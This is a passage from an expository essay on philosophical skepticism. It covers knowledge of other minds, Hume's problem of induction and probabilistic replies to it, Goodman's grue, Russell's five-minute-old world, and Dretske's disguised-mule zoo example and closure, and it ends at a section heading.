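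Gomes also notes that small children know that their mothers are angry, yet have no beliefs about which hypotheses explain which data. One could reply, as with Mill's argument, that the explanation justifies the belief even if nobody arrived at it that way, but then it is unclear what makes the child's own belief knowledge. He asks, too, whether neuroscience might explain behavior better than mental states do and so replace the mental explanation. If nerve signals explain why your hand jerked back, it is hard to see what your pain adds to the explanation.

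Someone who thinks pain is a state of the nervous system can easily answer that the two explanations describe the same cause. Someone who believes zombies are possible cannot say this, because a zombie has the same nerves as everyone else and its hand jerks back for the same reasons. Pargetter's argument is therefore much stronger against puppets and clockwork than against zombies, where it depends on something like Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects.

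### Seeing that someone is angry

Mill and Pargetter both accept the first step of the skeptic's argument, that all I observe of other people is their behavior. Nathalie Duddington rejected it in a 1919 paper, arguing that we know other minds as directly as we know physical things. Her contemporaries seem to have paid little attention, and in 1931 H. H. Price called the view extremely paradoxical. It found more support among the phenomenologists, who tried to describe experience as we live it. Max Scheler wrote that we take ourselves to be directly acquainted with a person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing, and thought that only a bad theory would make anyone deny it.

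In 1984 the British philosopher Colin McGinn objected that it sounds wrong to say "I saw the pain in his foot". Defenders of perception answer that it sounds fine to say "I heard the anger in her voice". Fred Dretske thought the dispute didn't matter, because we can see *that* something is so without seeing the thing itself. Anyone can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing its heat. Similarly, he thought, Sally can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, as long as he wouldn't look angry to her in those conditions unless he was. She may need to know him well for this, so his wife can often see that he is angry when a stranger cannot.

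This is a good account of how we know what people feel, but it does not answer the thick doubt about whether they have minds at all, and Dretske does not claim that it does. He holds that Sally can know that Tom is angry although she cannot know, and merely presupposes, that he is a thinking, feeling being. He can hold this because he rejects closure. His position is very uncomfortable for those who accept closure, since Tom could not be angry if he were a zombie.

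John McDowell, a philosopher at Pittsburgh, also wanted to answer the thick doubt. He argued that a person in pain and a clever actor do not share the same behavior, because the person in pain is expressing pain and the actor only seems to be. Somebody who sees a genuine expression of pain therefore sees something that could not be there without the pain, and so she can know that the person is in pain. An actor may still fool her, but that does not mean she sees only movements of the face when the pain is real.

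The skeptic will object that a person cannot tell from the inside which case she is in. Ichikawa faced the same objection about dreams when he counted a waking person's perceptions as part of that person's evidence, and the two replies succeed or fail together. Both show that the skeptic has not proved that our evidence is as poor in the good case as in the bad one, but neither gives someone already worried about zombies a way to stop worrying.

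### How people learn the word "pain"

Another group of philosophers questions whether the skeptic understands his own hypothesis. The skeptic supposes that he knows from his own case what pain is, and then asks whether anybody else has it. Wittgenstein thought this step is much harder than it looks. I can imagine the pain in my hand moving to my arm, but to imagine your pain I have to imagine a pain I do not feel on the model of one I do. If I have only ever experienced pain as mine, it is not obvious how I could form the idea of a pain that isn't, or how I could even think about other minds, let alone know about them.

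Norman Malcolm, who also drew on Wittgenstein for his views about dreaming, called it a "fundamental error" to believe that people learn what thoughts and feelings are from their own case. Suppose I attach the word "pain" to a sensation just by attending to it. The next time I use the word, nothing will distinguish using it correctly from only seeming to, so Wittgenstein concluded that we cannot speak of correctness here.

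Vaaja describes a different account, suggested by Wittgenstein, of how children learn the word "pain". A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying. Saying "it hurts" is then a new way of behaving when in pain. On this view, crying out is a criterion of pain, as opposed to a symptom. Wittgenstein illustrated the difference with angina. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a certain bacillus, finding the bacillus in a man's blood is the criterion for saying that he has it. His sore throat is only a symptom, which experience has taught them to associate with the disease. Mill treats groans as symptoms of pain. If they are criteria, then anyone who understands the word already knows to apply it to people who groan, and doesn't need an argument from analogy to do so.

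P. F. Strawson reached a similar conclusion in 1959 without relying on how children learn. He argued that I cannot ascribe experiences to myself unless I am prepared to ascribe them to others as well. I could not ascribe them to others if they belonged to something I could never pick out in anyone else, such as a soul. He concluded that our basic concept must be that of a person, a single thing with both a body and experiences. A skeptic who starts with his own mind and tries to reason from it to other minds is already using a concept that he could have acquired only by treating others as persons too.

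There are good reasons to think this family of arguments fails, though if it worked it would be the most satisfying reply of all, because the skeptic could not state his doubt without giving it up. One problem is that, on a common reading of Wittgenstein, an actor can satisfy the criteria for pain without being in pain. McDowell objected that such criteria cannot give me knowledge, because for all I know the other person feels nothing. Defining pain as a certain kind of behavior would rule that out, but as Vaaja points out, that is behaviorism, which Wittgenstein took care to disown. McDowell's own view is that the actor only seems to satisfy the criteria. This relies on his account of perception, and the skeptic can again reply that I cannot tell from the inside which case I am in.

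Gomes gives a second reason in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*. He argues that Strawson and Malcolm depend on verificationism, the view that the meaning of a word is tied to the way we find out whether it applies. I find out about my pains by feeling them and about yours by watching you, but without verificationism this difference doesn't show that "pain" has two meanings. Strawson also needs a version of verificationism to rule out ascribing experiences to souls. Few philosophers are verificationists now, so few should be persuaded by these arguments as they stand.

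Finally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, having a concept does not guarantee that anything falls under it. Seventeenth-century villagers had public signs for identifying witches and taught them to their children, but there were no witches. Strawson may have shown that anyone who understands "pain" must be ready to say that other people are in pain, but the skeptic asks whether it is true when we say it.

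### Whether other minds are a special case

Jerry Fodor wrote in 1994 that it had become harder to believe in a special problem about knowing other minds, "as opposed to other anything elses". Gomes agrees with him about one version of the problem, which he calls the problem of error. The skeptic compares a good case, in which Priya seems angry and is, with a bad case, in which she seems angry and isn't. The skeptic argues that I can't tell the two cases apart, so my evidence is the same in both, and therefore I don't know that she is angry in either. Gomes points out that one can make the same argument about a hallucination, or about the supposition that the world began five minutes ago with all our memories in place. The possible replies are also the same. McDowell's, for instance, applies his general view of perception. Gomes provisionally concludes that the problem of error is not peculiar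 to minds.

But he thinks there is a better version, which he calls the problem of sources, and that philosophers in the early twentieth century were mostly concerned with this one. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true: if I know something, there is some means by which I know it; there is no means by which I can know about another person's mind; and I do know about other people's minds. The second claim is tempting because I know my own mind by introspection, which cannot tell me about anyone else's, while perception seems not to reach far enough and inference seems too unreliable. The problem does not depend on imagining zombies. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) agrees that this is the more troubling worry, because epistemologists have largely come to accept the possibility of error.

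Gomes points out that we usually know what people think because they tell us, a source of knowledge that the debate has neglected. Stroud and Quassim Cassam have objected that I cannot learn anything by being told unless I already know that the speaker has a mind. Gomes answers that many philosophers reject a similar claim about perception, that I cannot learn anything by seeing it unless I already know that I am perceiving. The objection repeats step 4 of the argument from dreaming, and we seem no more obliged to accept it here than there. Gomes also doubts that our knowledge of other minds must have a single source. People know things about Sri Lanka from books, from friends and from having been there, and nobody finds that puzzling.

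McGinn, in *Problems of Other Minds*, says the problem is "in a class by itself" and divides it into three. The logical problem is that no amount of information about a person's body entails anything about her mind. He admits that induction and the external world raise problems of the same kind. The perceptual problem is that human senses pick up very little of what is relevant. We look at faces from a few feet away, while a dog can smell fear, and some other creature might taste our hormones. The phenomenological problem is that other minds never appear to us in experience as tables do, so nothing in experience forces us to believe in them.

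McGinn is right that people know very little about one another and are aware of it, which is why it is easy to interest a child in this kind of skepticism. But his perceptual problem is a form of the thin doubt. A keener sense of smell would tell me that my neighbor is afraid only if I already knew that she feels fear when she smells that way. The problem is also not limited to minds. McGinn says that dogs do not know the external world better than we do, but a dog can tell who walked past a tree an hour ago, which its owner cannot do.

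McGinn and Scheler disagree about the remaining problem, the phenomenological one, although both claim to be describing ordinary experience. They may be describing different things. As McGinn says, nobody seems to see a mind in the way they see a hat. But a parent whose child has just shut her fingers in a door seems to see, rather than infer, that the child is in pain.

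## Tomorrow's sunrise: doubt about induction

A person could answer every doubt discussed so far and still have to justify her expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. Even if she is awake, undeceived and surrounded by people with minds, and remembers the sun rising every morning of her life, she can only infer that it will rise again. She does so by induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The famous argument against such reasoning comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), not from Descartes. Hume published it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and gave a shorter version in the fourth section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* in 1748.

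The passage in Descartes closest to doubt about induction is in the Third Meditation, where the meditator reflects that his life can be divided into countless parts, none of which depends on the others. So the fact that he existed a moment ago doesn't entail that he exists now, unless some cause preserves him by, in effect, creating him afresh. Hume would agree that the past doesn't guarantee what comes next, but Descartes uses the thought as a step toward proving that God exists and doesn't conclude that predictions are doubtful. He also believed that God guarantees the regularity of nature, since in the *Principles of Philosophy* he derives the laws of motion from God's unchanging way of acting. Readers who reject his proofs of God can't rely on that guarantee.

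### Hume's argument

Hume came to the problem by asking how people reason about causes. They remember many flames, and remember feeling heat near each of them, so when they see another flame they expect heat. Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, asks whether reason or imagination takes them from the flame to the heat. If it were reason, he says, it would rely on the principle that cases we have not experienced must resemble those we have, and that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". This is now called the uniformity principle, and most of the argument concerns what could support it. Applied to the sunrise, and slightly simplified from the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, the argument runs as follows:

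1. I have not observed tomorrow's sunrise, so any reason I have to expect it must come from an inference from what I have observed.
2. Every such inference takes the uniformity principle for granted.
3. An argument for the uniformity principle must be either a demonstration or an argument from experience.
4. A demonstration proves only what it would be contradictory to deny, and it is not contradictory to suppose that the course of nature will change.
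5. An argument from experience takes the uniformity principle for granted, so using one to support the principle would be circular.
6. So no good argument supports the uniformity principle.
7. So no reasoning leads from the sunrises I have observed to tomorrow's.
8. Therefore I am not justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, and I do not know that it will.

Hume supports step 4 by appealing to what we can conceive. We cannot conceive of two and three making six, but we can imagine the sun not rising tomorrow. In the *Enquiry* he calls the claim that it will not rise "no less intelligible a proposition" than the claim that it will.

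Step 5 answers the most natural reply, that the uniformity principle has an excellent record. Each day people have expected the next to be like the days before it, and they have been right. But all those successful predictions are in the past. To conclude from them that the next prediction will also succeed, we have to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

Hume considers an attempt to avoid the circle by appealing to powers. On this view, bread that has nourished people must have a power to nourish, so it will nourish them again. Hume grants for the sake of argument that the bread had such a power when they ate it. Their experience still does not show that the same bread keeps the power, much less that a similar-looking loaf has it. If someone replies that such powers have always lasted in the past, Hume will ask the same question about that inference.

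Astronomy does not help either, for the same reason. We have much better grounds for expecting the sunrise than a tally of past mornings, since we know that the solar system is stable and will remain so for billions of years. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism points out, that knowledge also comes from induction. Astronomers assume that gravity will work tomorrow as it has up to now.

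Hume's argument covers a whole domain of beliefs, those about anything nobody has observed, which includes the future but also things like the fish in an unexplored lake. It does not affect what I perceive now, what I remember or what I can deduce from these. Unlike the argument from dreaming, it does not need a scenario in which someone is deceived. It also does not depend on infallibilism. A fallibilist may say that past sunrises are a good reason to expect another, even though they do not prove it. According to Stroud's 1977 book on Hume, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* follows here, Hume would ask what makes them a good reason. Any answer would have to assume that what has gone together in the past is a guide to what will go together in the future.

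### Whether Hume was a skeptic about induction

Hume concluded that we expect the sunrise because of custom, or habit. After we have often seen two things together, seeing one makes us think of the other and believe that it will follow. He compared this to a natural instinct and said that we can no more avoid it than we can avoid loving someone who benefits us. He thought we are safer with this instinct than we would be relying on reasoning, which is slow and often goes wrong.

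Hume does not seem to be telling people to give up induction. Later in the *Treatise* he gives eight rules for judging causes and effects, including that the same cause always produces the same effect, and he says that one carefully conducted experiment can be enough to establish a cause. Don Garrett and David Owen therefore read the argument as psychology. On their view, Hume asks what mental process produces our predictions and shows that it is not reasoning, so the argument ends at step 7. Others, including Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg, think that Hume was attacking only the rationalist belief that some inductive conclusions can be demonstrated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hume also argues against support from experience, which would be unnecessary if demonstration were his only target.

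Hume's early readers seldom found a skeptical argument about induction in his work, and the idea that induction needs a special justification became prominent only in the twentieth century. In a 1926 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad said that Hume had exposed a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. The German philosopher Leibniz had seen the difficulty before Hume. In 1670 he argued that if we needed induction to establish the principles on which induction depends, we would need further principles for that induction, and so on forever. He concluded that these principles must come from reason, which Hume denied.

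Garrett and Owen seem to be right about Hume's question, since he asks what "determines" us to pass from the flame to the heat. But a skeptic can add step 8 even if Hume did not. The American philosopher of science Wesley Salmon writes that the basic problem is whether the evidence supports the conclusion, however anyone arrived at it, and an appeal to habit does not answer that. If a man habitually expected the opposite of whatever had happened before, we could use Hume's psychology to show that he was unusual but not that he was unreasonable. Bertrand Russell thought that there was "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity" unless someone could answer Hume.

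### Nine sunrises

Perhaps we can avoid the problem by using past sunrises to calculate how probable another one is. Suppose a woman who knows no astronomy has watched the sun rise nine days in a row. To calculate the probability that it will rise on the tenth, she needs to say how probable she thought each possible outcome was before she started watching. These probabilities are called her prior.

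Each day the sun either rises or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024 possible sequences for ten days. If she has no reason to favor any of them, it may seem fair to give each a probability of 1/1,024. After nine sunrises, only two sequences remain possible, one in which the sun also rises on the tenth day and one in which it does not. They started out equally probable and both fit what she has seen, so the probability of a tenth sunrise is 1/2. It was 1/2 before she started watching, so she has learned nothing about the tenth day, and she would learn nothing about the next day from nine million sunrises either.

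The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started from a different prior. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and treated every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Over ten days, this makes each of the eleven possible totals, from zero sunrises to ten, equally likely, with a probability of 1/11. Only one sequence contains ten sunrises, so its probability is 1/11. Ten sequences contain exactly nine, because the missing sunrise could fall on any of the ten days, so each has a probability of 1/110. After nine sunrises in a row, the same two sequences remain, but the one with a tenth sunrise is now ten times as probable as the one without. The probability of a tenth sunrise is therefore 10/11.

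| | Every sequence equally likely | Every total equally likely (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of ten sunrises | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| Prior probability of nine sunrises, then none | 1/1,024 | 1/110 |
| Probability of a tenth sunrise after nine | 1/2 | 10/11 |

Laplace's rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that something will happen again after it has happened on all *n* past occasions. He applied it to 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one on another sunrise.

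The logician John Venn found it hard to take the rule seriously, because it gives odds of two to one after a single case. He mocked an example from his contemporary Jevons, in which a person who sees a pilot fish with their first shark may bet two to one that the next shark will have one too. Venn asked what would count as the same event happening again, and whether the fish would have to swim at the same distance, in the same ocean and in the same season. He also complained that the rule treats the universe as a bag of black and white balls from which we draw one at a time.

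Even if the rule is sensible, it does not answer Hume, because someone has to choose the prior. Both priors in the table come from the idea that we should treat possibilities equally when we have no reason to prefer one. They differ in which possibilities they treat equally, and neither choice is contradictory, so no demonstration shows that Laplace's is right. The woman cannot choose by experience either, because she needs a prior before she can infer anything about the tenth day from her experience. If she argues that people who used Laplace's prior have predicted well so far, she still needs a reason to think that they will continue to do so. Hume raised the same two difficulties about the uniformity principle.

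Many priors lie between these two. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a family of rules that differ only in a number, *k*, which sets how slowly we learn from experience. When there are two possible outcomes and one has occurred in all nine trials so far, the probability that it will occur again is (9 + *k*)/(9 + 2*k*). If *k* is 1, this is Laplace's 10/11. If *k* is 10, it is 19/29, or about 0.66, and as *k* grows the probability falls toward 1/2.

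The calculation does help us see what the uniformity principle would have to assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a natural way to formalize the principle is to assume that the order of the observations makes no difference to their probability. That assumption is not enough, because it also holds in the first column of the table, where the woman learns nothing. She must also expect, before seeing any of the days, that they will tend to be alike. Colin Howson concluded that probability theory is a kind of logic for induction, which lets us work out what to predict from an assumption about the world but does not supply the assumption.

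### Supporting induction by reason alone

Some philosophers reject step 4 and argue that reason can support induction without help from experience. Immanuel Kant argued that we could not experience objective events unless we understood them as having causes. If so, we can know that every event has a cause without learning it from experience. But we could know this without knowing what the causes are. If the sun stopped rising because of a cause nobody had noticed, Kant's principle would still hold.

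David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster defend induction by appealing to explanation. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, we infer that it is biased rather than put the run down to luck. They argue that a long run of sunrises also needs an explanation, and that the best one is a law of nature that makes the sun rise. Such a law would also apply tomorrow. They believe that reason alone can tell us that the best explanation is probably true.

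A skeptic can propose a law that holds only until tonight and explains every sunrise so far as well as a law without a time limit would. Foster replied that the time-limited law would be more mysterious, since we would want to know why it stopped. He is probably right, but his argument also needs the premise that nature is unlikely to be mysterious in this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this without relying on what nature has been like so far.

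Donald Williams and David Stove tried to justify induction without appealing to laws. They started from the mathematical fact that most large samples from any population closely match it. They argued that the sample we have observed therefore probably matches its population, so most unobserved cases are probably like the observed ones. This does not follow, because how far we should trust a particular sample depends on which populations were likely before we drew it. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 urns in a warehouse contain equal numbers of black and white balls. If I draw ten balls from one of the urns and nine are white, I have probably drawn an unusual sample from an ordinary urn. Saying how many of the urns are ordinary requires choosing a prior, which is the difficulty Williams and Stove hoped to avoid.

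Roger White made a related suggestion in 2015, that the world would have to be arranged in a very specific way for induction to fail, so such worlds are only a small fraction of the possibilities. Gerhard Schurz replied with a mathematical result from the study of machine learning. If every possible sequence of events is equally likely, no method of prediction can be expected to do better than guessing. This is the case in the first column of the table, so White needs some other way of measuring the fraction of worlds in which induction fails.

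### Using induction to support induction

Other philosophers accept that only induction can support induction and deny that this is a fault. They argue that inductive inferences have mostly led to true conclusions so far and will therefore probably continue to do so. Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises, and everyone agrees that such an argument is worthless. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to show that the same rule is reliable. The argument from induction's past success is rule-circular but not premise-circular, since its premise is only about the past.

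James van Cleve argued in 1984 that a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion. As an externalist, he held that a reliable rule can give us justified beliefs even if we have not yet shown that it is reliable. On this view, if induction is reliable, we can use it to learn that it is.

The standard objection is that bad rules can pass the same test. Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened. Counter-inductive predictions have nearly always failed, so by counter-induction the next one will succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may trust a way of reasoning until we have specific reasons to doubt it, and that we have plenty of reasons to doubt counter-induction, because it has usually led to false conclusions. This is a good reason for us, but it uses induction, and someone who followed counter-induction would take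 the same failures as a reason to trust the rule.

Van Cleve can admit that his argument would not convert such a man. Nor can we use logic to convert a person who refuses to reason logically. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that *p* is true and that *p* implies *q*, but will not conclude that *q* is true. Achilles keeps adding premises saying that *q* follows from what the tortoise has already accepted, and the tortoise accepts each of them and still refuses. Most people do not conclude from this that logic is unjustified. David Papineau said that the inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much", but it does let those who already trust induction check that their beliefs are consistent. They might have found from the record that induction usually failed. But someone who doubts induction because of Hume cannot use the argument to regain her confidence,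 since she would have to trust induction first.

### Reichenbach's pragmatic defense

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, thought that Hume's argument was unanswerable but that we still have a good reason to use induction. He compared us to a sick man whose doctor does not know whether an operation will save him but knows that nothing else could. The man has a reason to have the operation even though he has no reason to think it will work.

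Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find out how often something happens in the long run. Suppose we keep a record of the fraction of days on which the sun has risen. This fraction may settle toward a fixed value, called its limit, or it may never settle. Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the fraction observed so far is close to the limit, and to correct this estimate as more days are recorded. If there is a limit, anyone who follows the rule will eventually get as close to it as they like and stay that close. If there is no limit, no method can find one, so either way we have nothing to lose by using induction.

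This argument is valid, but it supports too many rules. A woman could suppose for the first million days that the sun will never rise again, whatever she has seen, and then start to follow Reichenbach's rule. If there is a limit, she will find it too. Reichenbach replied that his own rule was simpler to use and carried the smallest risk, but his argument about the long run does not show that the simpler rule is more likely to be right about tomorrow. The economist John Maynard Keynes famously remarked that in the long run we are all dead. One can correctly reply that a method which fails in the long run cannot be counted on in the short run either, but success in the long run still doesn't tell us what to expect tomorrow.

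Reichenbach compared us to a fisherman in an unexplored part of the sea, who should cast his net because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange objected that trying induction may risk a loss. If the fisherman might lose his only net, he has to consider how likely he is to catch something, and Reichenbach conceded that we cannot know this.

Schurz has developed the idea further since 2008. He asks us to compare methods of prediction, including soothsaying, by their results so far and to give more weight to those that have done better. He showed that a particular way of doing this, which he calls meta-induction, will in the long run predict as well as the best of the available methods, whatever happens. Ordinary induction has done much better than its rivals up to now, so meta-induction favors it. The proof does not assume that nature is uniform, which makes this the most impressive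 successor to Reichenbach's argument. Tom Sterkenburg has pointed out that the proof justifies following meta-induction, which would mean abandoning ordinary induction if another method started to do better. At most, then, the proof gives us a reason to use ordinary induction for the next prediction. It gives us no reason to believe that the prediction will be true, only that we could not do better in the long run with any of the other methods we have.

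### Popper's science without induction

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument and concluded that science can do without induction. He thought scientists propose bold theories and then try to refute them. A single day without a sunrise would refute the claim that the sun rises every day, though no number of sunrises can prove it. Popper therefore held that scientists can learn from experience using only deductive logic.

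But we then have no reason to prefer one unrefuted theory to another. Observation has refuted neither the theory that the sun rises every day nor the theory that it has risen every day so far but won't rise tomorrow. A farmer deciding whether to get up early tomorrow needs to know which to rely on, and he can't work that out by deduction. Popper said we should prefer theories that have survived severe tests, which he called well corroborated. But if corroboration only describes how a theory has performed up to now, it doesn't help the farmer, and if it is a reason to expect the theory to go on performing well, Popper is using induction after all.

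### Strawson on what "reasonable" means

P. F. Strawson thought the demand to justify induction was confused. In 1952 he argued that being reasonable about matters of fact simply means fitting our beliefs to the strength of the evidence, and that the evidence for a generalization is stronger the more numerous and varied its favorable instances are. We can judge whether a particular prediction is reasonable by looking at the evidence for it. But Strawson compared asking whether induction in general is reasonable to asking whether the law of the land is legal. We can use the law to decide whether an act is legal, but there is no further law by which to judge the whole legal system.

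Strawson is probably right about how we use the word "reasonable". If a man has seen the sun rise every day of his life and sees no evidence against its rising tomorrow, we call him reasonable for expecting it, and we would not understand someone who agreed about the evidence but thought him unreasonable. BonJour objected that a reason to believe something, in the sense that concerned Hume, must be a reason to think it is likely to be true. A community could use "reasonable" to mean "in agreement with the oracle", but that would not give its members any reason to think the oracle was right. Strawson himself conceded that whether induction will continue to succeed is a further, factual question. On his view, it is reasonable to expect the sunrise, but this leaves open whether reasonable expectations tend to come true.

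### Grue emeralds

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that Hume had overlooked a further problem. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future moment *t*, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before *t*. Every emerald examined so far has been green and, since it is not yet *t*, also grue. If past cases are a guide to unobserved ones, we may infer that all emeralds are green, but we may equally infer that they are all grue. An emerald first examined after *t* will be green according to one prediction and blue according to the other.

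Similar words create a problem for Laplace's rule. Suppose we say that the sun "grises" on a day if it rises on one of the first nine days or fails to rise on any later day. If the sun has risen on all nine days so far, it has also grised on all nine, so by Laplace's rule the probability that it will grise on the tenth day is 10/11. But grising on the tenth day means not rising. The rule therefore gives a probability of 10/11 to a sunrise on the tenth day if we describe the first nine days as risings, and the same probability to no sunrise if we describe them as grisings.

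Hume asked what entitles us to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Goodman's example shows that we do not know what this assumption means until we know which resemblances count. Everyone already treats some resemblances as a basis for prediction and not others. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on all her birthdays, but she doesn't expect to be under 40 on her next one. So even a proof that nature is uniform would not by itself justify expecting green emeralds, because a world in which all emeralds are grue is also uniform.

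Goodman argued that "grue" is not obviously defective just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced "bleen", which applies to blue things that someone observes before *t* and to green things that nobody observes before *t*. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define our word "green" as "grue if someone observes it before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

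Goodman's solution was that we should make predictions with "entrenched" words, meaning words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. "Green" is entrenched and "grue" is not. This describes our practice fairly well, though critics complain that it would make it hard for scientists to introduce new terms. It also does not explain why the words our ancestors happened to use should fit tomorrow's emeralds. Replying that they have fitted so far assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption Hume asked us to justify.

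John Norton and Samir Okasha take Goodman's example to show that there is no single uniformity principle. Every child has a mother, but it does not follow that some woman is the mother of every child. Similarly, each inductive inference may depend on some assumption about the world even if no single assumption is common to them all. A chemist who melts one sample of an element and concludes that all samples melt at that temperature is assuming something about elements, not about nature in general. She can support this assumption with other observations, which depend on different assumptions. If so, step 5 is false, because her argument is never circular.

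This describes science better than a tally of sunrises does, but it replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly, and Okasha suggests that an infinite regress may be less bad than a circle. Neither reply will satisfy a skeptic who wants to know about tomorrow. The chemist learned each of her assumptions, however specific, from past cases and now applies it to cases nobody has observed, and the skeptic can ask at every stage what entitles her to do that.

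### A world that began five minutes ago

Hume's argument assumes that the past sunrises happened, but a skeptic can doubt them too. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell pointed out that it is logically possible that the world came into existence five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with people in it who "remembered" a past that never happened. Their diaries, their scars and the fossils in their museums would also be five minutes old. Russell did not take the hypothesis seriously, and thought it tenable but uninteresting. He used it to show that remembering happens in the present, and that seeming to remember an event does not entail that the event took place. The hypothesis reverses Descartes' remark about the parts of his life, since his existing now, with all his apparent memories, does not entail that he existed a moment ago.

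We cannot use experience to refute the hypothesis without relying on what is in doubt. If a man checks his memory of last summer against a photograph, he assumes that the photograph is more than five minutes old. If he argues that his memory has usually been right, he has to remember when it was right. Frank Ramsey noticed that even someone who tests memory by experiment must remember the results. Someone who doubts that the sun will rise tomorrow can wait and see, but nothing that happens later will show whether it rose yesterday.

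*A General Pattern of Skeptical Argument* applies one skeptical argument, modeled on a passage in Hume, to beliefs about the past, the future, other minds and physical objects. The argument starts from the claim that a person is directly aware only of her own present experiences, including her present memories, and must justify every other belief by inference from these. The inference cannot be deductive, because she could have the same experiences in a world that began a moment ago or is about to end. It cannot be inductive either, if the only good inductive reasoning is to generalize from instances. To learn by generalizing that memories usually match past events, she would need cases in which she was directly aware of both the memory and the event, but she is never directly aware of past events.

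The weakest part of this argument is the premise that all good inductive reasoning generalizes from instances, because we also infer the best explanation of our evidence. If a man remembers walking home in the rain, his boots are muddy and his neighbor remembers the rain too, a real storm explains all three facts. If the world began five minutes ago, the match between them is a coincidence, or else whatever made the world arranged it for no reason we can think of. Armstrong, BonJour and Foster defend induction with the same kind of reasoning, and it faces the same objection here. The skeptic will ask why the better explanation is more likely to be true. We cannot answer that better explanations have usually been true in the past, because he doubts that there was a past.

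## Mules painted as zebras: whether single doubts add up

Doubt about induction or the past would undermine a great many beliefs at once, but a skeptic can also challenge one belief without challenging those related to it. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known example in *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A father and son at the zoo see several striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". The boy asks what they are, and his father says they are zebras. Most people would say that the father knows this. But if the animals are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised to look like zebras. Does the father also know that they are not disguised mules?

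A zoo visitor has seen the animals' stripes and the sign on their pen, but he would have seen the same things if the zoo had painted some mules and put them there. He has not questioned the keepers or looked for paint. Dretske concludes that the visitor does not know that the animals are not disguised mules.

This scenario casts doubt on a single claim. Even if the animals are painted mules, the father is still at the zoo with his son, and the giraffes in the next enclosure are still giraffes. He could also settle the question with paint stripper or a DNA test, as Smith suggests, whereas Descartes' meditator has no way to test whether a demon is deceiving him.

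Dretske showed how to construct similar scenarios for other claims. To cast doubt on the claim that a wall is red, we choose an incompatible color, such as white, and add a circumstance that would make a white wall look red, such as clever lighting. If the wall is red, it is not a white wall lit to look red, but people seldom check the lighting when they look at a wall.

In his 2016 paper, Smith turns the example of the zoo into a skeptical argument with the help of closure and a principle he calls "no knowledge without evidence". According to this principle, if a hypothesis describes a way things could be, and a person has no evidence against it, then she is not in a position to know that it is false. The argument runs as follows:

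1. A visitor who has only looked at the animals and the sign has no evidence against the hypothesis that they are disguised mules.
2. So, by the principle of no knowledge without evidence, she is not in a position to know that they are not disguised mules.
3. If she knew that they were zebras, then by closure she would be in a position to know that they are not disguised mules.
4. Therefore she does not know that they are zebras.

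Dretske accepts step 2 but avoids the conclusion by rejecting closure. Philosophers who want to keep closure have to find something else wrong with the argument.

### What visitors know about zoos

Pritchard's *In Defence of Closure* (2022) rejects step 1. He imagines an ordinary zoo visitor, Zula, who has no training in zoology and has not inspected the animals. She still knows that the zoo is reputable and that reputable zoos do not deceive their customers. She also knows that disguising mules would be difficult and expensive, that somebody would notice, and that the zoo would then face penalties. All of this is evidence that the animals are not disguised mules, and she had it before she reached the pen.

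Zula could not tell a zebra from a well-painted mule by looking, though a zoologist might. She may still know which she is looking at, because people often know such things without being able to see the difference. Pritchard knows that a man at his local mall is not Kanye West, however good the resemblance, because Kanye West is very unlikely to be there dressed like that. He says that such evidence "favors" one possibility over another even though it does not let anyone tell them apart by sight.

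Dretske had already considered this reply. He admitted that the mule hypothesis is not very plausible, given what we know about people and zoos, and that a visitor might well ask why the zoo authorities would do such a thing. But he thought this shows only that the hypothesis is unlikely, not that the visitor knows it is false. This standard seems too strict. A woman who has never seen her bank's vault surely knows, only from her knowledge of how banks operate, that the staff did not spend last night filling it with sand.

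A better objection is that small children seem to know they are looking at zebras, although they know nothing about zoo finances. Carter and Pritchard (2016), in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*, agree that a child can know this just by looking, because she can tell zebras from elephants, penguins and other things she might plausibly see at a zoo. In their view, she needs evidence against disguised mules only once she is aware of that possibility or ought to be. If she then has no such evidence, she no longer knows that the animals are zebras. Oddly, this means her older brother could take away her knowledge merely by mentioning mules. Still, a child who took him seriously might stop believing that they were zebras, and then she would lose her knowledge anyway.

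Carter and Pritchard add that a visitor needs better evidence if someone gives her a reason to suspect fraud. If a zoo employee tells Zula that the animal is a painted mule, replying that zoos are generally honest may not be enough.

### The exceptional zoo

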